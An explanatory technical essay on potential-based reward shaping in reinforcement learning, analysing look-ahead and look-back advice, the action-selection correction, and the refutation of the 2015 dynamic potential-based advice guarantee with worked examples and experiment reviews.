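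The jump pushes the estimates back each time. When exiting has the higher estimate in state 2, the value of moving out of state 1 rises, which raises the value of moving out of state 2 until it exceeds that of exiting. Both values of moving then fall. A slow learner would therefore tend to hover around the point where both actions in state 2 have an estimate of 0.7. There, state 1 is worth 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and state 2 is worth 0.78/0.9 ≈ 0.86. If the agent exits state 2 with probability p, the value of state 2 is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.7, so p is about 0.55, and the agent follows correct advice on little more than half of its visits.

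The gap condition also does not guarantee that an agent will find the optimal policy. Suppose that in a single state, staying pays 0.2 and exiting pays 1, with γ = 0.9. Staying forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the action gap is 1, and a potential of 0.5 on staying is within it. The optimal policy is stable, with shaped values of 1.5 for staying and 1 for exiting. However, an agent whose current policy is to exit will not switch to it. Staying for one step and then exiting is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so without advice the agent would switch to staying, but with the advice the shaped value of staying is only 0.6. A suboptimal policy can therefore be stable too, which cannot happen under an ordinary reward.

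Behboudian and colleagues observed a similar failure on a two-by-two grid, where an agent without the right correction never reached the optimal policy. In their case, though, the potential changed during training.

### A cart-pole agent that balanced for 80 steps

A 2015 experiment may show the same problem in a larger task. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, advising them to push towards the side the pole leans to. The agent pushes the cart left or right at each step, and an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 45 degrees or after 10,000 steps. The only reward is a penalty for dropping the pole.

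They mainly studied a method that learns its potential, but they also tested a simpler variant, which they called myopic. This variant uses the advice reward as the potential, so Φ(s,a) is 0.1 for a recommended push and 0 for the other. They describe it as the closest of their variants to the 2003 look-ahead framework. They ran each variant 50 times for 100 episodes, and the table gives the average number of steps per episode over the last tenth of each run.

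| Learner | At its best γ | At γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 5,115 (γ = 0.8) | 5,115 |
| Myopic potential | 8,618 (γ = 0.99) | 80 |
| State potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 (γ = 0.99) | 3,745 |
| Advice added directly to the reward | 9,511 (γ = 0.99) | 6,357 |

At γ = 0.8, an agent given sensible advice thus balanced the pole for less than a fiftieth as long as one given no advice. Bad luck can't explain this, because the standard error was 0.3 steps. If that was taken over the 50 runs, their results differed by only about two steps on average. The agents had also learned hardly anything, since they averaged 66 steps over all 100 episodes. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the myopic variant was especially sensitive to γ but do not explain why.

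A missing correction is an obvious possible explanation. According to the paper, the agents used ε-greedy selection and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that also passes each error back to recent actions. The paper gives the rule for biased greedy selection when it discusses the learned potential, and notes that the rule is the same as plain greedy selection if the potential starts at zero. The myopic potential does not start at zero, and the paper doesn't specify whether its agents added it back. Sarsa(λ) would not have made up for such an omission, because it passes errors backwards in time, and the bonus for an action comes before the action.

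One of their arguments suggests that they thought of the advice as acting only through the reward. In it, an expert recommends the same action in two successive states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, the shaping reward between the two states is 1 − 1 = 0, and they conclude that the information is lost. With biased greedy selection, the information would be kept, because the agent would still add 1 to the recommended action's value in each state when choosing. This argument is only a hint about what their code did.

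The gap condition suggests how γ could matter. The paper does not give the size of the penalty, so this example assumes it is 1. A fall k steps away then lowers an action's value by γᵏ, and the action gap can't exceed γᵏ in a state where no push can cause a fall within k steps. This limit drops below 0.1, the potential of a recommended push, at 11 steps with γ = 0.8 and at 230 steps with γ = 0.99. An uncorrected agent with γ = 0.8 would therefore push the wrong way whenever a fall was more than about ten steps away, and by the time the penalty outweighed the potential, it might be too late to keep the pole up.

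This explanation is a hypothesis with some weaknesses. The calculation gives only an upper bound on the gap. A good controller can usually recover from one wrong push, so the real gap may be well below 0.1 in most states at γ = 0.99 too, yet the myopic agent did well there. The learner shaped with the state potential, which needs no correction, also did worse than the unshaped learner at γ = 0.8, so some of the damage must have another cause.

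A corrected agent probably would not have done so badly. With biased greedy selection, it would have learned like an unshaped agent whose value estimates start 0.1 higher for the recommended pushes, and the unshaped agent reached 5,115 steps at the same γ. The correction creates a difficulty when an agent shares estimates between similar states, as this one did, but the potential changes abruptly only where the pole passes through the vertical. Running the myopic variant at γ = 0.8 with and without adding Φ back would show whether leaving out the correction explains the poor result.

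### Later uses of look-ahead advice

Some later papers that use look-ahead advice do state the correction. Xiao and colleagues describe how to recover the original greedy policy from the shaped values, and *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeats the step.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents the 1999 formula and its guarantee, then calls the look-ahead form "also valid (and more expressive)". The passage doesn't mention that an agent using the look-ahead form has to choose its actions differently. Someone who implemented that form from this description would probably leave out the correction.

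A method called VIN-RS does use the advice this way. Sami, Otrok and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Shaping Using Convolutional Neural Network*, train a neural network to produce the potential from images of the environment. The network outputs one number per action, which estimates how likely it is that the state and action lie on an optimal path. These numbers serve as Φ(s,a) in the look-ahead formula. The agent then mixes two action values,

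α × (original value) + (1 − α) × (shaped value)

and adjusts its policy to make actions with a high mixed value more likely. (α is a mixing weight here, not the learning rate.) No step of the published algorithm adds the potential back. Sami and colleagues nonetheless present VIN-RS as potential-based and write that such shaping does not affect an agent's ability to reach optimal decisions.

If the shaping rewards are discounted in the usual way, the shaped value is Q − Φ and the mixture is Q − (1 − α)Φ. In the Atari experiments, α was 0.9, so the agent ranks actions by Q − 0.1Φ. The error is a tenth of the error in Q − Φ, and the best action's potential can exceed another's by up to ten times the action gap before the ranking changes. On two simulated robots, Hopper and Half Cheetah, α was 0.6, which allows only two and a half times the gap. A network that works well gives the best actions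 the highest potentials, so the error lowers their values the most.

VIN-RS still did well in the reported tests. Sami and colleagues compared it with PPO, a widely used algorithm for learning policies, on 20 Atari games with ten million training steps each. They report an improvement on 14 games in one part of the paper and 13 in another, and name five on which it did worse, including Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. It also beat PPO on all four simulated robots.

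These results do not show that the correction is unnecessary. The small weight on the shaped values may have kept the error below most of the action gaps. Much of the benefit may also have come from the part of the potential that is the same for all actions in a state, which is harmless without a correction. VIN-RS changed the network and added look-ahead advice at the same time, so comparing it with an earlier method based on a different network can't separate these effects. Sami and colleagues did not run a version that adds Φ back, so we don't know whether the missing correction contributed to the five losses.

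## Look-back advice and the limits of its guarantee

Look-back advice, the other form of potential-based advice, compares the potential of the current step with that of the previous step. An agent that took action a_{t−1} in state s_{t−1} and now takes a_t in s_t receives the shaping reward

F = Φ(s_t,a_t) − Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ

On the first step of an episode there is no previous action, so the second term is zero. Look-back advice adds an action's potential to the reward at once and subtracts that potential, divided by γ, on the next step, whatever the agent does there. Dividing by γ makes the two amounts cancel after discounting. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 1 adds 1 to the reward now and subtracts 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 one step later, which is 1 when discounted back.

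Both forms of advice use the same differences in potential, but at different times. Multiplying the look-back reward of the next step by γ gives γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), the look-ahead reward of the present step. Under look-ahead advice, an action's potential has already been added when the agent evaluates the action, so only the subtraction remains. Under look-back advice, the potential is both added and subtracted after the agent chooses the action, so the two can cancel within the action's value. Wiewiora and colleagues therefore claimed that look-back advice works with plain greedy selection.

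That claim is correct if the learner attributes each penalty to the action that caused it. The simplest version of Sarsa doesn't do this, and it can permanently prefer the wrong action.

### The 2003 argument

Starting from step t, the discounted shaping rewards are Φ(s_t,a_t) − Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ, then γΦ(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t,a_t), and so on. Each potential cancels against the charge on the following step. In an endless task with discounting and a bounded potential, only −Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ survives. The agent settled that amount on the previous step, so its current choice cannot affect it. Averaging over the ways in which the agent arrives in s gives

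Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − E[Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1}) | s_t = s]/γ

The average is the same for every action a because the policy chooses actions using only the current state. Once we know that the agent is in s, its next action gives no further information about how it got there. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, writes out this step for a closely related case. It replaces the task's reward with differences between successive action values, which have the form of look-back advice with the action values as the potential. The resulting values differ from the original ones by an amount that depends only on the state.

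Suppose left is worth 7 and right 9, γ is 0.9, and the agent's previous action had a potential of 2 on half its visits and 0 on the others. Look-back advice then subtracts an average of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 from both values, giving 5.89 and 7.89. Right is still better by 2, so greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection need no correction.

Wiewiora and colleagues said that an agent using look-back advice must learn on-policy, which means estimating the value of the policy it follows, as Sarsa does. Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy while following a more exploratory one, so its shaping rewards depend on a different mix of previous actions than the greedy policy would produce. They also said they had no proof that an agent with look-back advice converges.

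The usual proofs do not apply, because they assume that the average reward for an action in a state is fixed. *RUDDER* classifies look-back rewards as second-order Markov, meaning they depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. When the agent changes its policy, it reaches a state by different routes, which changes the average reward for every action there. Look-ahead advice had a similar problem, which was solved by its equivalence to setting initial values. That solution does not work here, because the previous step's potential enters the error, and in general no choice of initial values for the table can reproduce its effect.

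Xiao and colleagues published a convergence theorem that covers both forms of advice for an actor-critic learner, which adjusts its policy directly. They prove it for look-ahead advice and state that the proof for look-back advice "follows similarly". The theorem doesn't cover agents that choose by comparing action values, as Sarsa agents do.

### Results on the 2003 gridworld

Wiewiora and colleagues also tried look-back advice on their 10-by-10 grid. The potential for advantages, which had led the look-ahead agent to abandon a good route, helped the look-back agent. The potential for state values, which suits look-ahead advice, made the look-back agent start badly.

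The timing of the rewards explains both results. With the advantage potential, if the previous move was good, a move away from the goal immediately earns −1 − 2 = −3, while a move towards it earns −1. With the learning rate of 0.02, the first update lowers the estimate for the bad move by 0.06 and the estimate for the good move by only 0.02. The agent starts with no preference but quickly learns which way to go. It also receives the penalty again each time it makes a bad move. Under look-ahead advice, the same potential acts only as a set of starting values, whose influence fades with experience.

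A state potential gives every action in a square the same immediate shaping reward, because F then depends only on the current and previous squares. The reward for approaching the goal therefore arrives one step late. Suppose the agent moves one square towards the goal and then moves back. The mistaken step back earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and the next action earns −1 − 1.25 = −2.25, even if it moves towards the goal. A good move can receive credit only later, through the estimate for the square it led to. Early in training, when all those estimates are still uninformative, the agent learns from rewards attached to the wrong actions.

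Wiewiora and colleagues argue from their theory and experiments that the choice between the two forms should depend on the properties of the potential. On this evidence, a designer who knows how good the states are should use look-ahead advice, and one who only knows which action to prefer should use look-back advice.

### A worse action that wins

The derivation adds up the rewards along the path the agent follows, whereas one-step Sarsa adds the immediate reward to the table's estimate for the next state and action. That estimate is an average over all the agent's visits to that pair. The difference matters in a task with only two states.

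Each episode begins in state s, where the agent has two actions. Action a₁ gives a reward of 0 and action a₂ gives 0.5. Both lead to state s′, whose only action gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The best policy is to take a₂. The designer wrongly recommends a₁ by giving it a potential of 1 and the other two actions a potential of 0.

In s′, the shaping reward is 0 − 1/γ if the agent arrived by a₁ and 0 if it arrived by a₂. The table has a single entry for s′, so if the agent takes a₁ with probability p, this entry settles at

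Q′(s′) = −p/γ

The entries for s then settle at

Q′(s,a₁) = 0 + 1 + γ(−p/γ) = 1 − p

Q′(s,a₂) = 0.5 + 0 + γ(−p/γ) = 0.5 − p

The worse action, a₁, has a value 0.5 higher than the other action's, whatever p is. The values of both actions include the average charge p in s′, although only a₁ causes it. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes a₁ 95% of the time and learns the values 0.05 and −0.45. If its exploration gradually stops, p approaches 1 and the values approach 0 and −0.5. The agent then takes a₁ every time and receives no reward, when it could have received 0.5.

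An agent can meet all the usual conditions for Sarsa to converge and still choose a₁. So there can be no general proof that one-step Sarsa converges to an optimal policy when it uses look-back advice and a table indexed by the ordinary state.

The shaping reward does not cause the failure, because the policy with the highest shaped return is still the right one. The full shaped return is 1 + γ(−1/γ) = 0 after a₁ and 0.5 after a₂. One-step Sarsa fails to find this policy because the averaging in s′ hides which action caused the −1/γ penalty. Q-learning would make exactly the same updates in this task, since s′ offers only one action, so learning on-policy does not prevent the failure.

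When all the actions in a state lead to the same next state, as here, the agent ranks them by Q + Φ. Advice under one-step Sarsa then works like a permanent bonus, and the agent prefers a wrong action if its potential exceeds the best action's by more than the action gap. Bad advice is therefore dangerous, while good advice only widens the best action's lead. The reverse is true of look-ahead advice without the correction.

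This may be why look-back advice did well on the gridworld. An agent that has learned the way to the goal but explores one time in ten, as the 2003 agents did, moves away from the goal on about 5% of steps. The average refund in the next square is then around 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so a one-step learner's estimate for a bad move would still include about 1.9 of the 2-point penalty. The learner would estimate the loss from a wrong turn at nearly twice its true value. When the advice is correct, this error makes the agent favor the right move more strongly, so the experiment would not reveal it.

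Look-back advice is still safer than adding the same potential to the reward as a plain bonus. Under look-back advice, an agent that moves back and forth to collect a bonus for one of the two moves loses that bonus on every return move, so without discounting, the advice adds no net reward over a round trip.

### Longer returns and eligibility traces

Sarsa can also use more than one actual reward before it relies on the table. A two-step target is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²Q, where Q is the estimate for the state and action two steps ahead, and a three-step target includes one more reward. The λ-return, where λ is between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of all these targets, with weight 1 − λ on the one-step target, (1 − λ)λ on the two-step target, (1 − λ)λ² on the three-step target, and so on. Once the episode ends, all the remaining weight goes to the full return. When λ is 0, the agent learns by one-step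 Sarsa, and when λ is 1, it uses the full return without the table's estimates.

The agent can start updating before the later rewards arrive by keeping an eligibility trace for each state and action. This is a number that rises when the agent takes that action in that state and then shrinks by a factor of γλ on every step. Whenever the agent computes an error, it corrects every entry in proportion to its trace. The 2015 cart-pole agents used this method, called Sarsa(λ). If the agent applies its corrections only when the episode ends, they add up to the same change as learning from λ-returns.

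Traces let a charge reach the action that caused it. In the two-state task, a₁ earns its bonus of 1, and one step later comes the charge of 1/γ. The trace for a₁ has by then shrunk to γλ, so it passes back γλ × 1/γ = λ of the charge. The other 1 − λ of the bonus has no matching charge of its own, only the average charge from s′. The values settle at

Q′(s,a₁) = (1 − λ)(1 − p)

Q′(s,a₂) = (1 − λ)(0.5 − p) + λ × 0.5 = 0.5 − (1 − λ)p

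The difference between them is (1 − λ) − 0.5. The −0.5 is the true difference, and the advice adds the first term, which is 1 − λ times the difference in potential.

| λ | Advantage of a₁ from the advice | Learned value of a₁ minus that of a₂ | Action preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | a₁ (worse) |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | a₁ (worse) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | a₂ (better) |
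| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | a₂ (better) |

Wiewiora and colleagues recommended multiplying the potential by 1/(1 − λ) when an agent uses look-back advice with traces. This is a reasonable way to keep the advice strong, because at λ = 0.9 nine tenths of an action's bonus disappears after one step, and a potential ten times as large makes up for the loss. But the larger potential also restores the advice's long-run effect. With a potential of 1/(1 − λ) on a₁, the learned values are again 1 − p and 0.5 − p for every λ below 1, and the agent prefers the worse action, as it did under one-step Sarsa. The rescaling therefore removes the protection that a high λ would have given against bad advice.

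A high λ also helps when the agent's observations leave out something that happened earlier. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that Sarsa(λ) has had empirical success in such tasks. Look-back advice creates such a task even if the agent could originally observe everything relevant, because the reward in s′ now depends on an action that s′ does not record.

### Mountain car

Wiewiora and colleagues' second experiment was on mountain car, the task with the weak-engined car in a valley. Their look-back advice was the rule of thumb to accelerate in the direction of the car's current velocity. Over 20 runs, the advice reduced the time spent in early learning by 75%. The best value of λ they found was 0.2 with advice and 0.9 without.

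If traces cancel advice, we would expect this shift in λ. At λ = 0.2 about 80% of a potential remains after the next step, while at 0.9 only 10% does, unless the designer rescales it. The averaging in s′ is also likely here, since a single push changes the car's speed only slightly. An advised push and its opposite therefore lead to similar states, and a learner that shares estimates between similar states would spread the deductions over both.

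Another explanation could be true at the same time. Without advice, a mountain-car agent gets no useful signal until it reaches the top, and a high λ carries that signal back quickly over many steps. An advised agent gets feedback on every push, so it has less need for long traces, whether or not they weaken the advice. Repeating the experiment with the potential rescaled for each λ would help separate the two effects. If the best λ rose again, the weakening of the advice would be the more likely explanation.

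The advice in this experiment was good, so the faster learning does not show whether the agent could have recovered from bad advice. To test that, Wiewiora and colleagues would have had to advise the car to push against its velocity and check whether it eventually learned to ignore the advice. In a Sarsa agent with λ = 0.2, most of that bad advice would stay in the learned values.

### When plain greedy selection is safe

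With look-back advice and full returns, plain greedy selection needs no correction in an endless task, and only a small change to the last step's reward in a task that ends. The return for each action includes the potential that the advice subtracts at the next step, so all the actions in a state have the same offset. For any fixed policy, the actions therefore rank the same as they would without advice. Policy iteration based on exact full returns would go through the same sequence of policies with or without look-back advice, whereas look-ahead advice with plain greedy selection can make it cycle among policies.

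Full returns are noisy because they include the randomness of every step until the end of the episode. The offset is also equal across actions only if the agent learned their values under the same policy. Suppose the agent used to arrive in s by an action with a potential of 1 and now arrives by an action with a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. If it has not retried some action in s since the change, its estimate for that action still includes the old offset of −1.11, while its estimate for the action it takes regularly no longer does. The agent therefore undervalues the neglected action by 1.11 relative to the regular one until it has explored the neglected action often enough to update the estimate.

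Adding the previous action's potential to the state solves both problems. If the potential takes two values, this at most doubles the number of states. In the two-state task, s′ becomes two states, one worth −1/γ and the other 0. One-step Sarsa then learns 1 − 1 = 0 for a₁ and 0.5 for a₂, which are the original values. F is now an ordinary reward, so the standard convergence proofs apply, to Q-learning as well as Sarsa, and the agent no longer has to learn on-policy. However, the agent must learn separately what to do in copies of a state that differ only in their shaping rewards.

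*RUDDER* contains a one-step method that suggests a third solution. Its learner can keep a separate estimate of the rewards after the immediate one. For look-back advice with discounting, let K(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from the next step onwards. The learner updates K(s,a) towards the next step's reward plus γK(s′,a′). The next step's shaping reward contains −Φ(s,a)/γ, so K(s,a) includes the term that subtracts the potential of its own action. In the two-state task, K is −1/γ for a₁ and 0 for a₂. The action values are the immediate rewards plus γK, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for a₁ and 0.5 for a₂, again the right answer.

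This repair turns look-back advice into look-ahead advice. The next step's look-back reward times γ is the look-ahead reward, so the immediate task reward plus γK is the value that a look-ahead agent learns. To compare actions, the agent adds the immediate bonus Φ(s,a), as in biased greedy selection. Without traces or extra memory, the look-back agent ranks actions correctly by using this correction, which look-back advice was meant to make unnecessary.

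### The last action of an episode

In an episodic task, the agent never takes the step that would subtract the potential of its last state-action pair. If the episode runs from step 0 to step T, the discounted shaping rewards therefore add up to γᵀΦ(s_T,a_T) instead of zero.

This leftover can change the optimal policy even for a learner that uses full returns. Suppose a state has two actions that both end the episode, one worth 1 and the other 0.8, and the designer wrongly gives the second a potential of 0.5. The shaped values are then 1 and 1.3. Because the episode is over, no later step subtracts the 0.5, and the agent keeps choosing the worse action.

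On the 2003 gridworld the leftover does little harm, because a deliberate move into the goal has an advantage of 0 and so leaves a leftover of 0. In other tasks, the designer should subtract Φ(s_T,a_T) from the reward on the last step. This replaces the missing subtraction of Φ(s_T,a_T)/γ one step later, which equals Φ(s_T,a_T) after discounting. In the example, the second action then earns 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8.

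The deduction has the same effect as setting the last action's potential to zero in that episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Grześ's rule for state potentials in the same terms. The program can make the deduction even when chance decides whether an action ends the episode, because it calculates the reward after seeing the result. As with Grześ's rule, it can also do this when an episode stops at a time limit.

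Another way to meet the requirement is to add a final state, where the agent takes one more step and receives the missing charge. *RUDDER* mentions adding an initial and a final state to make the shaping rewards sum to zero. For a one-step learner, however, a shared final state would act like s′ in the two-state task. Its value would average the charges for all the actions that end an episode, and the learner could again prefer the worse ending. *RUDDER* also suggests subtracting a constant from every potential, but its formula for the constant uses the episode's length and last action. A designer can't calculate the constant in advance if episodes end in different ways, and without discounting the formula divides by zero.

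Later work has generalized the idea of giving a bonus and later subtracting it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies it to intrinsic rewards, which an agent receives for things such as finding something new. In its method, generalized reward matching, the designer chooses when to subtract each bonus and may leave all the subtractions to the end of the episode. The paper proves that every valid scheme of this kind has an equivalent potential-based reward and preserves the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma gives two conditions for validity: the scheme must subtract every bonus in full by the end of the episode, and it must not depend on future bonuses. Look-back advice meets both if the designer makes the final deduction.

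These results concern the full return, so they do not extend to a one-step learner. If a deduction comes k steps after the bonus, and the states in between do not record the bonus, the traces pass only a fraction λᵏ of the deduction back to the action that received the bonus. For any λ below 1, a longer delay therefore lets the action keep more of its bonus. At λ = 0.9, it keeps 10% when the deduction follows on the next step, as in look-back advice, and about 88% when the deduction comes 20 steps later.

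## Learning a potential from arbitrary advice: the 2015 claim and its refutation

Both forms of potential-based advice require the designer to supply a potential, but experts often find it easier to give a reward, such as one point for every move to the right. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts any bounded reward function from an expert, the advice reward R†, and learns a potential for it while the agent learns the task. They claimed in their abstract that the method comes "with the same guarantee" of policy invariance as potential-based shaping. They also argued that the agent could use plain greedy action selection.

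Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, showed in 2020 that the guarantee does not hold. Under bad advice, an agent using the 2015 method can settle permanently on a bad policy. A correction to action selection fixes this, but in their tests the corrected method no longer sped up learning, even when the advice was good.

### Turning a reward into a potential

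The 2015 method is called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). The agent keeps two tables. One holds Q′, the action values under the shaped reward. The other holds the potential Φ, which the agent learns as if it were a value function for the reward −R†:

Φ_{t+1}(s,a) = Φ_t(s,a) + β[ −R†(s,a) + γΦ_t(s′,a′) − Φ_t(s,a) ]

Here t counts the agent's steps since training began, β is the learning rate for Φ, and a′ is the next action that the agent's main policy chooses. The shaping reward has the look-ahead form, except that it uses the latest version of the potential at each end of the step:

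F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′,a′) − Φ_t(s,a)

The minus sign in front of R† makes F match the advice. If the policy stays fixed, Φ converges to values that satisfy the Bellman equation for −R†:

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′,a′)]

Moving the terms around gives

γE[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a)

The left-hand side is the average shaping reward for taking a in s, so once Φ has converged, F equals R† on average. Suppose an agent repeats one action in one state forever, the expert gives a reward of 1 each time, and γ is 0.9. Then Φ converges to −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the shaping reward at each step is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

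A single shaping reward can differ from R† because it depends on the next state and action. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that the difference is γ times the gap between Φ(s′,a′) and its average. Since future advice rewards enter Φ with a negative sign, the agent gets more than R† when the next state and action have less advice reward ahead than average, and less than R† when they have more.

At the start of training, the advice has hardly any effect. If Φ is zero everywhere, the first move to a new state earns no shaping reward. The update then lowers the potential of an advised action, so F is positive the next time the agent takes that action. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected simple advice to take effect sooner than complicated advice. They also expected the method to be more robust if the advice rewards were all positive or all negative.

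The agent's policy changes during training, so the target for Φ moves. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore require the learning rate for Q′ to become vanishingly small compared with the one for Φ, which gives Φ time to settle under the current policy before Q′ changes much. They name the standard technique that would prove convergence under this condition but leave out the proof. In their view, Φ must converge for F to capture the advice, but policy invariance holds whether or not it converges.

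### Why a potential of zero seemed safe

To prove policy invariance, Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the discounted shaping rewards. The intermediate potentials cancel as usual, and they concluded that

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ₀(s,a)

where Φ₀ is the potential's initial table. An agent would then recover the original ranking by adding Φ₀ to its learned values. If the table starts at zero, there is nothing to add, so biased greedy selection becomes plain greedy selection. This would have made advice about actions as easy to use as a state potential.

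The proof extends a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko about state potentials that change during training. According to Bahrpeyma, the shaping reward must use the potential of s when the agent leaves it and the potential of s′ when the agent arrives there. The usual conditions on boundedness and terminal states also apply. The total shaping reward from the start is then −Φ₀(s₀) for every policy, so the optimal policies stay the same.

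With state potentials, the agent makes the same choices whether Φ₀(s) or a later Φ_t(s) remains after the cancellation, but when the potential also depends on the action, Φ₀(s, a) and Φ_t(s, a) can give different rankings of the actions.

### The 2015 experiments

Harutyunyan and colleagues first tested DPBA on the 20 by 20 grid, where the expert gives a reward of 1 for every move right or down. They compared it with an unshaped agent and with one that received the advice reward directly. Each agent learned by Sarsa with γ = 0.99 and explored one time in ten. They ran each method 50 times, for 100 episodes per run. The agent that received the advice directly got worse over time because it found a cycle of moves that kept earning the advice reward, and it stopped pursuing the goal. The DPBA agent reached the goal and learned much faster than the unshaped agent. The researchers took this as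 evidence that their method uses the advice in a "true potential-based manner".

They left out a comparison with the state potential x + y, which rises towards the goal, because this potential requires knowledge about states rather than actions. They note that it does better at the start because the agent doesn't have to learn it.

The second test was the cart-pole task. Over the last tenth of each run, the DPBA agent balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 steps out of 10,000, against 5,115 for the unshaped agent, with each agent using its best γ. Over all 100 episodes, the averages were 9,181 and 3,122. DPBA also beat the other shaping methods tested, including the myopic variant. It still came first, with 8,662 steps, when every method used a γ of 0.8.

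Behboudian and colleagues repeated both tests before criticising the method. They used the 2015 settings for the grid and a different version of cart-pole, in which an episode lasts at most 200 steps and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. The DPBA agent again learned faster than the unshaped one in both tasks. They therefore accept that DPBA can use an arbitrary reward as advice and that good advice speeds up learning, and dispute only the claim that DPBA leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

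### The wrong version of the potential

The error in the 2015 proof comes from using step zero for two different times. In the sum of shaping rewards, it is when the agent takes action a in state s, but in the rule about the initial table, it is the start of training. These times are the same only for the agent's first action.

Behboudian and colleagues redid the sum for an agent that takes a in s at an arbitrary time t. The shaping rewards from then on add up to −Φ_t(s,a), so

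Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ_t(s,a)

The agent therefore has to choose the action with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φ_t(s,a), using the current potential. This correction is needed even if Φ starts at zero, because Φ moves away from zero as soon as the agent learns anything from the advice. The agent keeps its table of Φ values between episodes, so even the first action of the second episode can need the correction.

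In the earlier example, two actions both end the episode, one worth 1 and the other 0.8. If the expert gives a reward of 0.5 for the worse one, its potential moves from zero to −0.5 and its shaped value becomes 1.3, so plain greedy selection picks it. Adding Φ₀ to the shaped values changes nothing, since Φ₀ is zero. Adding the current potential restores the original values of 1 and 0.8.

DPBA gives advised actions negative potentials. With look-ahead advice and plain greedy selection, a negative potential acts as a permanent bonus, which explains why good advice works so well in DPBA and why the agent can't unlearn bad advice.

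### Why no choice of initial potential could work

The conflict also follows, without summing any shaping rewards, from the result that F equals R† on average. Once Φ has converged, the agent learns from a reward whose average is R + R†. If it chooses actions by its learned values and finds the best policy for that reward, the policy is optimal for R + R†, but not necessarily for R.

For example, an expert could set R† to −2R. The total reward is then −R, so the agent looks for the policy that does worst at the original task. Therefore, if F comes to equal R†, policy invariance cannot hold with both arbitrary advice and plain greedy selection.

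The corrected identity leads to the same conclusion. Write Q†(s,a) for the expected discounted advice reward after taking a in s. Φ converges to −Q†, because the agent learns it from −R†. Substituting this into Q′ = Q − Φ gives

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q†(s,a)

which is the action value under R + R†. The 2015 condition on the learning rates makes this outcome more likely, since it keeps Φ close to its converged values while Q′ slowly changes.

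The converse that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 supports this argument. Apart from rescaling, only differences in a state potential are safe in every task. This result does not cover look-ahead advice in general, but it applies to DPBA once Φ has converged, because the average shaping reward is then R†(s,a), which depends only on the state and action. Plain greedy selection would therefore be safe in every task only if R† were already a difference in a state potential, up to rescaling, and DPBA was meant to free experts from that restriction.

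A method that accepts arbitrary advice therefore has to correct the way the agent selects actions, or else stop paying R† at some point.

### Bad advice on a two-by-two grid

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a four-square grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps, and moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is. A bad expert gives a reward of 1 for transitions that lead away from the goal.

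The agents learned by one-step Sarsa with γ = 0.3 and started with Q′ and Φ at zero. Their exploration rate fell from 0.1 to zero during training. Over 50 runs, the DPBA agent did not converge to the optimal policy, but an unshaped agent and an agent that chose actions by Q′ + Φ_t did.

The direct argument predicts this result. Consider an agent in a square next to the goal, and suppose the expert pays for stepping back from it. Entering the goal is worth 1. Stepping back earns 1 from the expert, returning earns nothing, and the agent can repeat this for as long as the episode lasts. With no time limit, the loop is worth

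1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 1/0.91 ≈ 1.10

The limit of 100 steps makes almost no difference at γ = 0.3. If the agent steps back only once and then enters the goal, it gets 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, which is slightly less than it gets by looping forever. The best policy for R + R† is therefore to keep avoiding the goal. This problem occurs for any γ above zero, because 1/(1 − γ²) is then greater than 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent would get about 50 by looping if episodes had no time limit.

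An agent that stops exploring too soon can also get stuck on a bad policy. To rule this out, Behboudian and colleagues repeated the test with initial exploration rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and DPBA still failed. By the direct argument, more exploration could only improve the agent's estimates of the values under R + R†, which favour the loop.

A poor choice of learning rates is also unlikely to explain the failure. Behboudian and colleagues tried four values for each of the two learning rates and reported the pair with the best learning curve for each method. DPBA failed even with its best pair, 0.2 for Q′ and 0.5 for Φ.

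### How the flaw escaped the 2015 tests

Behboudian and colleagues' explanation is that the 2015 paper never tested whether advice could lead the agent to a suboptimal policy. All the advice in its experiments was sensible. A permanent bonus for a good action does little harm, and over a short run it looks just like successful shaping.

This explanation is enough to account for the cart-pole result. The DPBA agent did best with γ = 0.4, the lowest of the tuned values. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that shaping gives the agent immediate feedback, so it needs to look less far ahead, and that a smaller γ also makes Φ more stable. But a small γ reduces the weight of the original reward. If the penalty for dropping the pole is 1, a fall three steps away lowers an action's value by 0.4³ = 0.064, which is less than the 0.1 reward that the expert gives for a single push. The agent was probably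 learning mainly to follow the advice, and the advice was good enough to keep the pole up.

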